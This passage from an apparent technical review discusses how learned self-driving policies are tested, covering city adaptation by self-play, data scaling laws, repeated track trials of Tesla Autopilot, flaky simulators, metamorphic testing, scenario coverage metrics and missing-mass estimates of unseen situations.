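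Training began with a policy cloned from human driving in Boston. A simulator built from Singapore's map placed cars at random starting points and gave each one a goal. Copies of the same policy drove all the cars and learned from each other's behaviour, which is called self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from moving too far from its original, human-like driving.

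Before self-play on Singapore's roads, the Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore test runs. Afterwards it succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on the saved version. The share of runs that failed after the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same kind of self-play on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, so the local map was important.

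Removing the difference between the training and test cities accounts for only part of the improvement. A policy cloned from 3,200 recorded scenarios in Singapore succeeded in 55% of runs. The change of city therefore explains perhaps 13 percentage points of the Boston policy's failure rate, and weak training explains most of the rest.

In the main tests, every moving vehicle ran the policy under test, so the cars may have avoided each other partly because they all drove alike. Wang and colleagues point out that a map does not contain local driving culture, and that their simulator leaves out cameras and detailed vehicle physics. They do not claim that the adapted policies are ready for the road.

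Fang and colleagues adapt SparseDrive while it is in use by adjusting fewer than 8,000 of its 86 million parameters. Their method makes the model's detections more confident and reduces the difference between the path it planned earlier and the path the car took. Collision rates fell in all three Singapore districts, from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village.

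A human was driving in these recordings, though, so each comparison between the plan and the car's real position gave the model a small demonstration of local driving. A driverless car would compare its plan with its own driving, which might be wrong in the same way. Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, where the method improved the driving scores of all five models, but those tests used noisy images, not a new city.

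### Fitting a curve to more data

Collecting more recordings might make some of these methods unnecessary. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra data helps. They trained a simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and no area appeared in both the training and the test data.

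Studies of this kind usually fit a power law,

E = βx^c,

where E is the error on the test data, x is the amount of training data, and β and c are constants estimated from the results. The exponent c is negative, so the error falls as the data grow. Taking logarithms gives log E = log β + c log x, which is a straight line. Researchers fit that line to the smaller training sets and extend it to predict what a larger one would achieve.

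Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If c were −0.1, every doubling would cut it by about 7%. The first doubling takes 16 more hours of driving, but doubling from 8,192 hours takes another 8,192. The amount of extra driving needed also depends strongly on the exponent. With c at −0.1, a developer who already has 8,192 hours needs about 870 more to cut the error by 1%. With c at −0.025, it takes about 4,050 more. These exponents are only examples, but a small mistake in the fit could lead to a very wrong budget. Naumann and colleagues compared four formulas for the curve.

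The curve also depends on the model and on how long it trains. In the experiments, a larger image network gained more from additional data once the training set was large. Training made 20 passes over the 16-hour set but only two over the 8,192-hour set, to save computing time. The largest set therefore had 512 times as much data as the 16-hour set but only about 51 times as much training.

Other studies found similar curves for driving in simulation. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained behaviour-cloning policies on increasing numbers of nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data. Closed-loop results improved with more data but levelled off at around 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. The levelling off is probably due to a limit of their fairly simple policy, not of driving data in general.

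Jeon and colleagues also cite a 2025 Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues, which found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. That result seems to conflict with *BridgeSim*, but both could be right. Larger versions of one model may improve on both kinds of test, even if open-loop scores are a bad way to choose between different models.

### Why a lower average leaves rare situations open

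In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. Suppose all three start with the same error. If the error then falls by 10% for lane keeping but rises by 10% for turns, the average error still falls by almost 9%. Naumann and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting a separate curve for each type of manoeuvre, which is impossible for situations that have no label.

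Very rare situations may not affect the curve. Something that happens once in 100,000 hours of driving has about an 8% chance of appearing in 8,192 hours of recordings, and doubling the recordings raises that to only 15%. Test sets are much smaller. Naumann and colleagues aimed to keep 2% of their data for testing, or roughly 170 hours, so a situation that happens once in 1,000 hours would probably be missing from their test set. The measured error could keep falling without showing how the policy handles that situation.

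Jeon and colleagues found direct evidence that average results can hide this kind of weakness. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a policy's internal values where nearby vehicles would be in the next few seconds. With more training data, the policies got better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier. Correcting a wrong prediction inside the network usually made the planned path safer, so the late predictions probably contributed to the danger.

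Developers can try to choose more useful recordings instead of collecting more. According to Jeon and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Naeinian and colleagues' results from Boston and Las Vegas suggest that where recordings come from can matter more than how many hours they cover. Some of Mallak and Maalouf's simulator results on varied training drives suggest the same. But developers can only search their recordings for kinds of rare situation that they or their software can recognise.

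## Repeated trials of the same situation

A recording contains each moment of traffic only once, so it cannot show testers whether a policy would do the same thing next time. To find out, they have to set up one situation and run it repeatedly, changing as little as possible.

### Three cars and a row of cones

*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) reports repeated trials with three 2018 Tesla Model 3s rented from private owners in North Carolina. The cars ran Autopilot, a driver assistance system that used learned perception but was not an end-to-end policy. Tesla has since changed Autopilot a great deal, so the results do not describe current cars, but they show how much behavior can vary between cars of the same model and between runs of the same car.

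In one test, researchers painted a lane shift like those at roadworks on a closed track and blocked the old lane with seven traffic cones. Each car approached ten times on Autopilot at 25 mph. The same person sat at the wheel every time and steered only to prevent a collision. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all ten runs, but Car 2 never did.

Bauchwitz and Cummings also expected Autopilot to tell the driver to take over. Every car did so in some runs but not in others. Car 1 gave the warning in six runs, Car 2 in three and Car 3 in seven. The difference between the cars could easily be due to chance. If all three were equally likely to give a warning, a difference at least this large would occur in about 18% of such experiments.

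In another test, the lane markings ended before two sharp bends and the driver ignored all warnings. The cars stopped safely in all 30 runs, but the first warning came at very different points. Car 2 gave its first warning within about 170 feet of the start of the first bend in five runs, and only after about 1,250 feet in the other five. Nine of Car 1's ten first warnings came between about 610 and 770 feet. The averages were similar, 686 feet for Car 2 and 737 feet for Car 1, so a tester who compared only the averages would have missed this difference.

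### Why Car 2 may have been different

Car 2 had a newer computer and all-wheel drive, and it ran in a different acceleration mode. On the track, it also had a different software version from Cars 1 and 3, though the main text and the appendix disagree about which versions those two had. Tesla had updated Car 2's software the evening before testing began, and the car's owner had noticed similar problems with earlier versions after fast charging.

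Each car had only one day on the track, so the weather and the angle of the sun also differed between cars. Bauchwitz and Cummings found no link between brightness and the warnings at the cones. In the bends, brighter conditions may have led to earlier warnings, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

Any of these differences could explain why Car 2 failed to avoid the cones. Another hundred runs with the same car on the same day would not have identified the cause. Installing Car 1's software on Car 2, or testing a second car with the newer computer, might have helped to identify it.

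### Later track tests

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested seven production cars in scenarios such as cut-ins and lane shifts, running each trial three times. *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features* reports considerable variation between manufacturers and between repeated trials of a single model.

AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, drove three car models towards a dummy cyclist crossing the road and reported collisions in 5 of 15 runs, or 33%. White (2022), a news report, said that the Subaru failed to detect the cyclist in all five of its runs, while the Tesla and the Hyundai braked. The 33% is therefore an average of a 100% failure rate for one car and 0% for the other two.

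Some functions are much more consistent. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (Harrington and Nagarajan, 2025) reports 148 tests of forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which five Model 3s approached stationary vehicles at 35 to 80 mph, by day and by night, over four calendar years. During that time Tesla changed from a system using radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras to one using cameras alone. The warnings were consistent and repeatable across all the software versions. A stationary car straight ahead is one of the plainest hazards a system can encounter, so this finding does not contradict the results with the cones. It concerns only the warnings, not how consistently the cars braked.

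Comparable trials of newer systems are hard to find. AMCI Testing, an independent firm, drove over 1,000 miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and its drivers had to intervene more than 75 times. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that the system could handle the same scenario dozens of times and then fail unexpectedly. AMCI has since completed another 1,000-mile evaluation. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports much better vehicle control but continuing, unpredictable mistakes in route planning and lane position.

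Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of data on the same system, describes tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results split by weather and time of day. These tests are closer to repeated trials, but traffic on a public route differs each time.

### What ten passes in a row show

If a car fails in a situation with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

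p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy passes all 10 of 10 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.259, or about 26%.

| Runs, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first three rows match the number of repeats per car in the Virginia Tech, AAA and Tesla Model 3 tests. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs.

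A system that fails once in about 33 attempts would still pass ten runs in a row 74% of the time. That failure rate would fit AMCI's description of dozens of successes and then a failure.

A few repeats are enough to find a large, consistent fault. Car 2 hit or would have hit the cones in all ten runs, so by the same calculation its failure rate was at least 74%. But that figure applies only to Car 2 as it was that day. The 30 runs provide little more evidence about Model 3s in general than three runs would, because each car did the same thing every time.

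### Simulators that give different results

Bulat and colleagues found that simulator runs can end differently even when they start from the same scene with the same random seed. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how often this happens by running TransFuser++ ten times on each of 220 short routes in CARLA. They counted two runs as having the same outcome if both had the same number of infractions of every kind.

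The outcome varied on 96 of the routes (43.6%), and 46 of those routes had three or more different outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles varied more than most other kinds of infraction. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes got ahead of the tested car before cutting in, which caused a severe crash. In other runs it cut in while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a lighter impact and finished the route.

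Comparing the records of repeated runs step by step shows where the variation began. If the policy's input is the same in both runs but its output differs, the variation began in the policy. If the input differs first, the variation began in the simulator. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the first difference was in the simulator's output, within the first three time steps.

The researchers also tested a simpler policy in another simulator, MetaDrive, where outcomes varied between repeated runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Repeatable simulation is therefore possible, though MetaDrive's scenes are simpler and contain no pedestrians.

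Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of variation between repeated runs of the same test. "Soft flakiness" is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, where a score might be the smallest distance to another vehicle. A test has "hard flakiness" if it passes in some runs and fails in others. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, the share of tests with hard flakiness ranged from 1% to 74%. An end-to-end system varied considerably more than a modular one, but they tested only one learned system of each type.

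Repeated trials of the same situation can differ for several known reasons. Pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even with a fixed seed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that positions in repeated CARLA runs deviated by up to 59 cm from their average. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer was using no more than 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also shows one lane-keeping model taking quite different paths along the same road in three simulators.

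Some of this variation is clearly simulation error. In one of Amini and colleagues' repeats, the car swerved off the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building. But other repeats looked realistic. In one pair, the car narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in the other. No two encounters on a real road are identical either, so a policy whose success depends on tiny differences may also be unreliable there.

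Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, that takes 25 hours. Testers should then report how many runs failed in each scenario, because a single pass or fail may be luck.

### Separating the sources of variation

A tester can isolate most sources of variation by holding the others constant:

| Source | How to isolate it |
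|---|---|
| Policy | Feed the same recorded sensor data into the same computer many times |
| Simulator | Compare the inputs and outputs of repeated runs step by step |
| Surroundings | Repeat the test with one car at different times and on different days |
| Sensors | Replace or recalibrate the sensors on one car |
| Vehicle | Test several cars with the same hardware and software |
| Software version | Test the old and new versions on every car |

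The policy itself can cause results to vary between trials because some models choose their actions partly at random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a robot whose policy may produce different actions from the same instruction and starting position. This differs from variation between training runs because the trained model stays the same.

On a track, a nested design can separate several of these sources in one experiment. The tester uses several cars, tests each on several days, and does several runs per day. For a measurement such as the smallest distance to the cones, the result of run r on day d with car c is

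y_cdr = μ + C_c + D_cd + R_cdr.

Here μ is the overall average, C_c is the difference due to the car, D_cd is the difference due to the day, and R_cdr is what still varies between runs on the same day. With n_C cars, n_D days per car and n_R runs per day, the variance of the measured average is

σ_C²/n_C + σ_D²/(n_C n_D) + σ_R²/(n_C n_D n_R),

where σ_C, σ_D and σ_R are the standard deviations between cars, days and runs.

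Suppose the standard deviation is 30 cm between cars, 20 cm between days and 10 cm between runs. Testing three cars for one day each, with ten runs per car as in the cone test, gives an average with a standard error of 20.9 cm. Increasing this to 100 runs per car reduces the standard error only to 20.8 cm. Testing six cars with five runs each, still 30 runs in total, reduces it to 14.8 cm. Repeating runs with the same car does little to improve the average when most of the variation is between cars.

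Each car needs at least two days of testing, because otherwise the tester cannot separate the effect of the car from the effect of the day. To compare two software versions, the tester should run both on every car, in random order if possible. If cars cannot go back to the older version, the tester can update a random half of them first and test the other half on the older version at the same time.

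### Metamorphic testing

Repeated runs also help testers interpret the effects of small, deliberate changes to a situation. In metamorphic testing, the tester states how a change should affect a policy's behaviour, without having to know the ideal behaviour before or after the change. Fail2Drive, by contrast, scores the two drives in each pair separately.

Suppose a policy has to drive past a parked white van. The tester runs this scene and records the car's sideways position y(t) at each moment t. Next, the tester makes the van yellow, changes nothing else, and records the new position y′(t). The colour should not matter, so the expected relation is

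max over t of |y(t) − y′(t)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance. The last step is to check whether the difference stays within it.

To choose the tolerance δ, the tester first repeats the scene with the white van. If the car's paths in these runs differ by up to 12 cm, a test with a tolerance of 10 cm could report a violation when nothing had changed. If the road leaves room for a difference of 30 cm, the tester can set δ to 30 cm. A path that is 55 cm further out with the yellow van then violates the relation. The tester should repeat the yellow-van run too, in case the first was unusual. If the white-van runs already differ by more than is safe, the policy has a problem whatever the colour of the van.

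Researchers use the same kind of relation for robots. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), the robot's path has to stay within δ of its original path after the lighting changes or an object is added out of the way. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) recommends that experts in the application set the thresholds and make them stricter where safety depends on them. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes Decictor, a tool that searches for minor changes to a driving scene that leave the best path unchanged but cause the car to depart from it.

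The tester cannot tell from a violation which of the two runs was worse, since the wider path around the yellow van might be the safer one. A policy that ignored every van would satisfy the colour relation, so testers also need relations in which the behaviour should change.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive such relations from German and Californian traffic rules. For example, adding a red light at a junction should make the car slow down. The system edits the light into a real driving image, generates a short video from it, and checks the driving model's response. It found up to 20.55% more violations than the baseline methods. But slowing down is a weak requirement, since a car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h and runs the red light still satisfies it. The edited videos are also not fully realistic, so some violations may be reactions to the editing.

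Researchers now apply similar tests to vision-language-action models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test that adds one hazard to a camera image and checks whether both the written reasoning and the planned six-second path respond to it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports the reverse test, which removes an object from the scene. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, but in some cases the new path did not match the stated manoeuvre, a mismatch that a tester who read only the explanations would have missed.

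## Measuring how much of the situation space has been tested

Repeated trials show how a policy behaves in a situation that testers chose, but not how many other situations there are. Testers try to measure how much of the situation space they have tested with scenario coverage. Counting the tested situations is fairly easy, but there is no full list of possible situations, so each coverage measure uses some substitute for that list.

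| Description of situations | What counts as 100% | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of parameter values | Some test uses each bin of each quantity | Most combinations of bins |
| Combinations of conditions | Every pair (or triple) of conditions occurs together in some test | Larger combinations |
| Tags from the operational design domain | Each tag occurs often enough in each category of scenario | Anything without a tag |
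| Graphs of traffic relations | Every listed pattern occurs, or every road user is part of one | Unlisted patterns, unusual speeds and distances |
| Clusters learned from data | Every cluster contains a tested scenario | Situations absent from the data, and differences the clustering ignores |

### Bins of parameter values

The simplest method divides each quantity in a scenario into bins and checks that the tests have used every bin. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran CARLA's built-in, rule-based autopilot through 1,024 simulated encounters. They binned five quantities: the car's speed (7 bins), the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and when the other road user appears (6). The tests used every bin at least once, so they reported 100% coverage.

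Nine well-chosen tests could have achieved the same figure, because no quantity has more than nine bins. The bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they classed as critical, which is more informative, provided that they identified the critical ones correctly.

### Pairs and triples of conditions

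Counting combinations is a stricter test. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as

CC_t = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where U_t is the set of all valid combinations of t conditions and D_t is the set of those that occur in the data. With t = 1, this counts single bins, and with t = 2 it counts pairs, such as a fast car and a short distance.

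The choice of t makes a very large difference. Suppose a tester had picked the 1,024 runs at random, with every bin equally likely:

| Conditions taken together | Possible combinations | Share that 1,024 random runs would cover | Runs needed for 100% (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 100% | 9 |
| 2 | 485 | over 99.9% | 72 |
| 3 | 3,325 | 94% | 504 |
| 4 | 11,274 | 36% | 3,024 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 6.5% | 15,120 |

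Real traffic has many more than five relevant conditions. Twenty conditions with five values each form 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Testing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 90 million years. But values from different conditions form only 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples, and each test includes 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A few dozen tests can therefore cover all the pairs, and a few hundred can cover all the triples.

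A list of tests that does this with as few tests as possible is a covering array. For example, with two kinds of weather, light and road, four tests cover every pair:

- dry, day, city
- dry, night, country
- wet, day, country
- wet, night, city

Each pair of conditions occurs once, but no test takes place on a wet country road at night, so a policy that fails only there would pass all four tests.

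Testers of ordinary software accept this risk because faults that appear only when many conditions combine are rare. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures. Kacker and Kuhn add in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six interacting variables. NIST also cites several studies in which tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

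This is good evidence for software in which a programmer wrote conditions such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", but much weaker evidence for a neural network. A network combines all its inputs at once, so there is no obvious reason why its failures should depend on six or fewer conditions. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) suggests that object-detection networks may be sensitive to particular combinations of an object's properties. That is a reason to test combinations, but it does not establish how many properties each combination should include.

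Testing a combination once also proves little if the policy fails there only some of the time. By the calculation for repeated passes, a single pass is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore requires a minimum number of tests in each cell, tests at the edges of the bins, and tests of all pairs or triples of the influential factors.

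*WM-Cov* (2026) instead combines coverage of single categories and of pairs into one number:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair.

Here Cov_d is the coverage of one dimension, such as the type of interaction, w_d is its weight, and α sets how much the single dimensions count relative to pairs. If the tests cover all the single categories but only 60% of the pairs, the total is 80% with α = 0.5 and 92% with α = 0.8. Testers should therefore report the coverage of single categories and of pairs as well as the total.

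Even a sensible coverage target may be infeasible. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that replacing the distance required by a purely statistical road test would take about ten times as many scenarios as developers could feasibly simulate. Computers have since become faster, but the estimate also assumed a representative catalogue of scenarios, which is harder to obtain than computing power.

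### Covering the domain and covering the recordings

Many test scenarios come from recorded traffic, so testers also need to know what the recordings contain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Type I measures how well the collected scenarios cover the operational design domain, and Type II measures how well they cover what happened in the recordings.

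A scenario catalogue can cover a recording well but the domain poorly, or the reverse. For example, a catalogue could describe every second of a recording made on sunny days and contain no rain. Another could include scenarios for every kind of weather in the domain but omit a motorcyclist who rode between the lanes in the recording.

For Type I, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to scenarios. If L is the set of tags, C the set of scenario categories, and N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, coverage is

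Cov_tag(n) = [1 / (n|L||C|)] Σ_l Σ_c min(n, N(l, c)).

Coverage is 100% when every tag occurs at least n times in every category. A test of this measure used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways that Tenbrock and colleagues had searched for cut-ins. It had ten categories, such as a cut-in or a braking vehicle ahead, and 18 tags. The rarest combination of tag and category occurred 12 times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. With n = 100, that combination would count as 12% covered.

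The 18 tags describe the type, position, relative speed and movements of the surrounding vehicles. None describes weather or light, so the 100% coverage figure does not account for either. Tags that covered the whole domain description would include both, and coverage would probably be lower.

For Type II, de Gelder and colleagues calculated the share of moments in the recordings that belonged to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%.

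A catalogue of scenario categories can cover 100% of a recording even if the categories are useless. De Gelder and colleagues point out that "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" together cover every moment of any recording. So they also count how many of the nearby vehicles take part in a scenario. Every vehicle within 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane did, but at 15 metres some did not, mostly because another vehicle was in between.

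Type II coverage rises when the software detects events that never happened, such as cut-ins, and falls when it misses real ones. It does not fall when the sensors fail to record something, such as a pedestrian, so de Gelder and colleagues treat completeness of the data as a separate requirement.

The two kinds of coverage also conflict. Adding categories helps to describe everything in the recordings, but the new categories often contain few scenarios, which makes it harder to find every tag in every category.

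### Graphs of traffic relations

Tags record which things are present in a scene but little about how they are arranged. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each traffic scene as a graph. The nodes are road users, and each link shows that one leads, follows, drives beside or approaches another. A program then searches each graph for 18 smaller patterns, such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles at a junction.

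One study compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six US cities, with 2,050 traffic scenes generated in the CARLA simulator. Its list of 18 traffic patterns covered 62% of the road users, and the rest were in arrangements not on the list. A vehicle left the lane ahead at a junction in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones.

The same pattern can appear in both sets but with different speeds. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the simulated traffic contained very few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 metres per second, a common range in the recordings. These gaps come partly from the script that generated the traffic, so other CARLA tests may not share them. Finding them is still useful because a developer can then add the missing scenes.

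Comparing two data sets in this way doesn't require a complete list of situations. The result is only as good as the recordings used as the reference, but it is much easier to interpret than a percentage of all possible traffic.

### Letting software define the categories

Software can also group recorded scenes without an expert's list of categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to compress three-second highway scenes with up to nine vehicles. The network represents each scene by one entry from a limited catalogue and then reconstructs the scene from that entry. Scenes with the same entry form a category.

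Roßberg and colleagues chose the size of the catalogue. As the number of categories in use rose from 64 to 128 to 253, the reconstructions became steadily more accurate, because the scenes within each category were more alike. But the larger catalogues did little to improve predictions of whether a vehicle would change lane next. The researchers found no measure that identifies the right number of categories.

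Another approach trains software to recognise categories that people have defined. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used 68 types of traffic conflict from a US study of human drivers to label 90,000 real scenes from the self-driving company Nuro. A vision-language model learned from 8,000 scenes that already had labels, then labelled 80,000 others. A smaller, faster model learned from the first model's labels and had an F1 score of 0.80 out of 1, a measure that falls with both missed and false labels.

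That accuracy is useful for sorting common scenes, but less so for rare ones. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in nine of 90,000 scenes, and the software also applies that label by mistake to one in every 1,000 other scenes. It will then produce about 90 false examples, and the type will look well covered even though most of its examples are something else. Somebody should therefore check the scenes that are given rare labels.

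### How long a rare type can stay hidden

None of these measures shows how much traffic falls outside the catalogue. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, estimate this by treating scenario types as coupons in an urn. Each recorded situation is one draw, and the driver may draw the same type again. As with a run of passes, the chance that a type of probability p is absent from S independent draws is (1 − p)^S. Setting this to 0.05, for a 95% chance of seeing the type, gives

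S = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

With p = 0.0001, S is about 29,956.

Hauer and colleagues also wanted every known type to appear, and they used simulation to find how many draws that would take. An invented catalogue of 15 motorway types needed 29,966 draws, almost the same number as before, and a catalogue of 45 types needed 30,312. A city catalogue of 30 types needed 47,876 because half of its types were nearly as rare as the hypothetical new one.

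One proposed rule for when to stop collecting data sets a required number of draws. For one catalogue, the calculated requirement was 46,561 draws at 99% confidence. Under this rule, a developer who has made 50,000 draws and found nothing new can treat the catalogue as complete for types that each have a probability of at least 0.0001.

The rule is reliable for one missing type but not for many. Suppose 100 types are undiscovered, each with a probability of 0.0001 per draw. After 30,000 draws, about five will still be missing, and the chance that all 100 have appeared is less than 1%.

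A probability of 0.0001 is also not very small. A car that meets 100 situations an hour will meet a situation type with this probability about once every 100 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will meet it about ten times an hour. For a type ten times as rare, the developer needs about 300,000 draws.

### Estimating the missing mass

Developers usually care more about how often a car will encounter some type of situation that nobody has seen than about any particular unseen type. This frequency is called the missing mass. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

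Take one of n recorded situations out at random. Its type is absent from the remaining n − 1 only if that type occurred exactly once in the whole sample. If f₁ types occurred once, the chance of this is f₁/n. The situation that was taken out stands in for the next one on the road, so the missing mass is approximately

M₀ ≈ f₁ / n.

If 40 types of situation occurred exactly once in 10,000 independent draws, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a type not yet seen is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A developer should therefore expect roughly four new types in the next 1,000 situations.

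The Good–Turing estimate depends only on the types that occurred once, so it is unstable in small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which three types of answer occurred once among 15 answers drawn from a language model. The estimate is 20%, but one more such type would raise it to 27%, and one fewer would lower it to 13%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when types seen once make up much of the sample. The correction would hardly change the result for the driving example.

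Seeing a type once may not be enough to train or test a policy on it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore define the probability of all types seen fewer than τ times:

B_n(τ) = Σ_x P(x) · 1{N_n(x) < τ}.

Here P(x) is the probability of type x, N_n(x) is the number of times it occurred in n draws, and the last factor is 1 if N_n(x) is below τ and 0 otherwise. When τ = 1, the expression equals the missing mass. A tester who wants at least 30 examples of each type can set τ to 30.

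### How finer categories change the estimate

Both estimates depend on how the tester sorts the situations. Suppose the categories in the example describe only manoeuvres and road layouts, and the tester then splits them by weather and light. The 40 types that occurred once still occur once, but a type that occurred twice, once on a dry day and once on a wet night, becomes two types that occurred once each. If splits like this produce 160 more types that occurred once, f₁ rises to 200 and the estimated missing mass rises from 0.4% to 2%.

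The estimate of the missing mass depends on how finely situations are categorized, even when the recordings and the road stay the same. Splitting categories can raise the estimate but never lower it. The estimate is zero with a single category called "driving" and 100% with categories so fine that no two situations match.

Pal and colleagues studied 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. The share of recordings in poorly covered types rose with each addition.

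Roßberg and colleagues repeated the urn calculation with their highway categories. These are the numbers of scenes needed for 95% confidence:

| Categories | New type with p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

When the hypothetical new type had a probability of 0.001, going from 64 to 253 categories raised the requirement ninefold. This is compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of categories hardly mattered, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two results contradict each other. The rarest type determines how long the collection takes, and in Hauer and colleagues' motorway catalogues that was always the hypothetical new type. The finer clustering into 253 categories probably produced some with only one of the 9,841 training scenes. Such a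 category has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, so seeing it again takes about 30,000 draws. When the new type has a probability of only 0.00001, it is again the rarest, and the number of categories makes almost no difference.

These figures do not establish requirements for real motorways. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common, so the categories have different frequencies in the data than on the road. They also had to run far fewer simulations than their target accuracy required.

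No set of categories is correct in itself, but a sensible rule is to split a category if the policy fails more often in one part of it than in the other. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign at roadworks and PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones. Roadworks with and without the sign should therefore be separate categories for TransFuser++, while the categories for PlanT 2.0 should be based on the cones. The categories may have to change with each new version of a policy. Testers can also calculate coverage with both coarse and fine categories and report both results.

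### Similar trips and changing traffic

Both estimates assume independent draws, but situations on the same trip tend to share the road, the weather and the traffic. Suppose 10,000 situations come from 100 trips. If the draws were independent, a type of situation that never appeared would probably make up less than 0.03% of all situations. In the worst case, the trips provide only 100 independent draws, and the tester can conclude only that the type probably occurs on less than 3% of trips.

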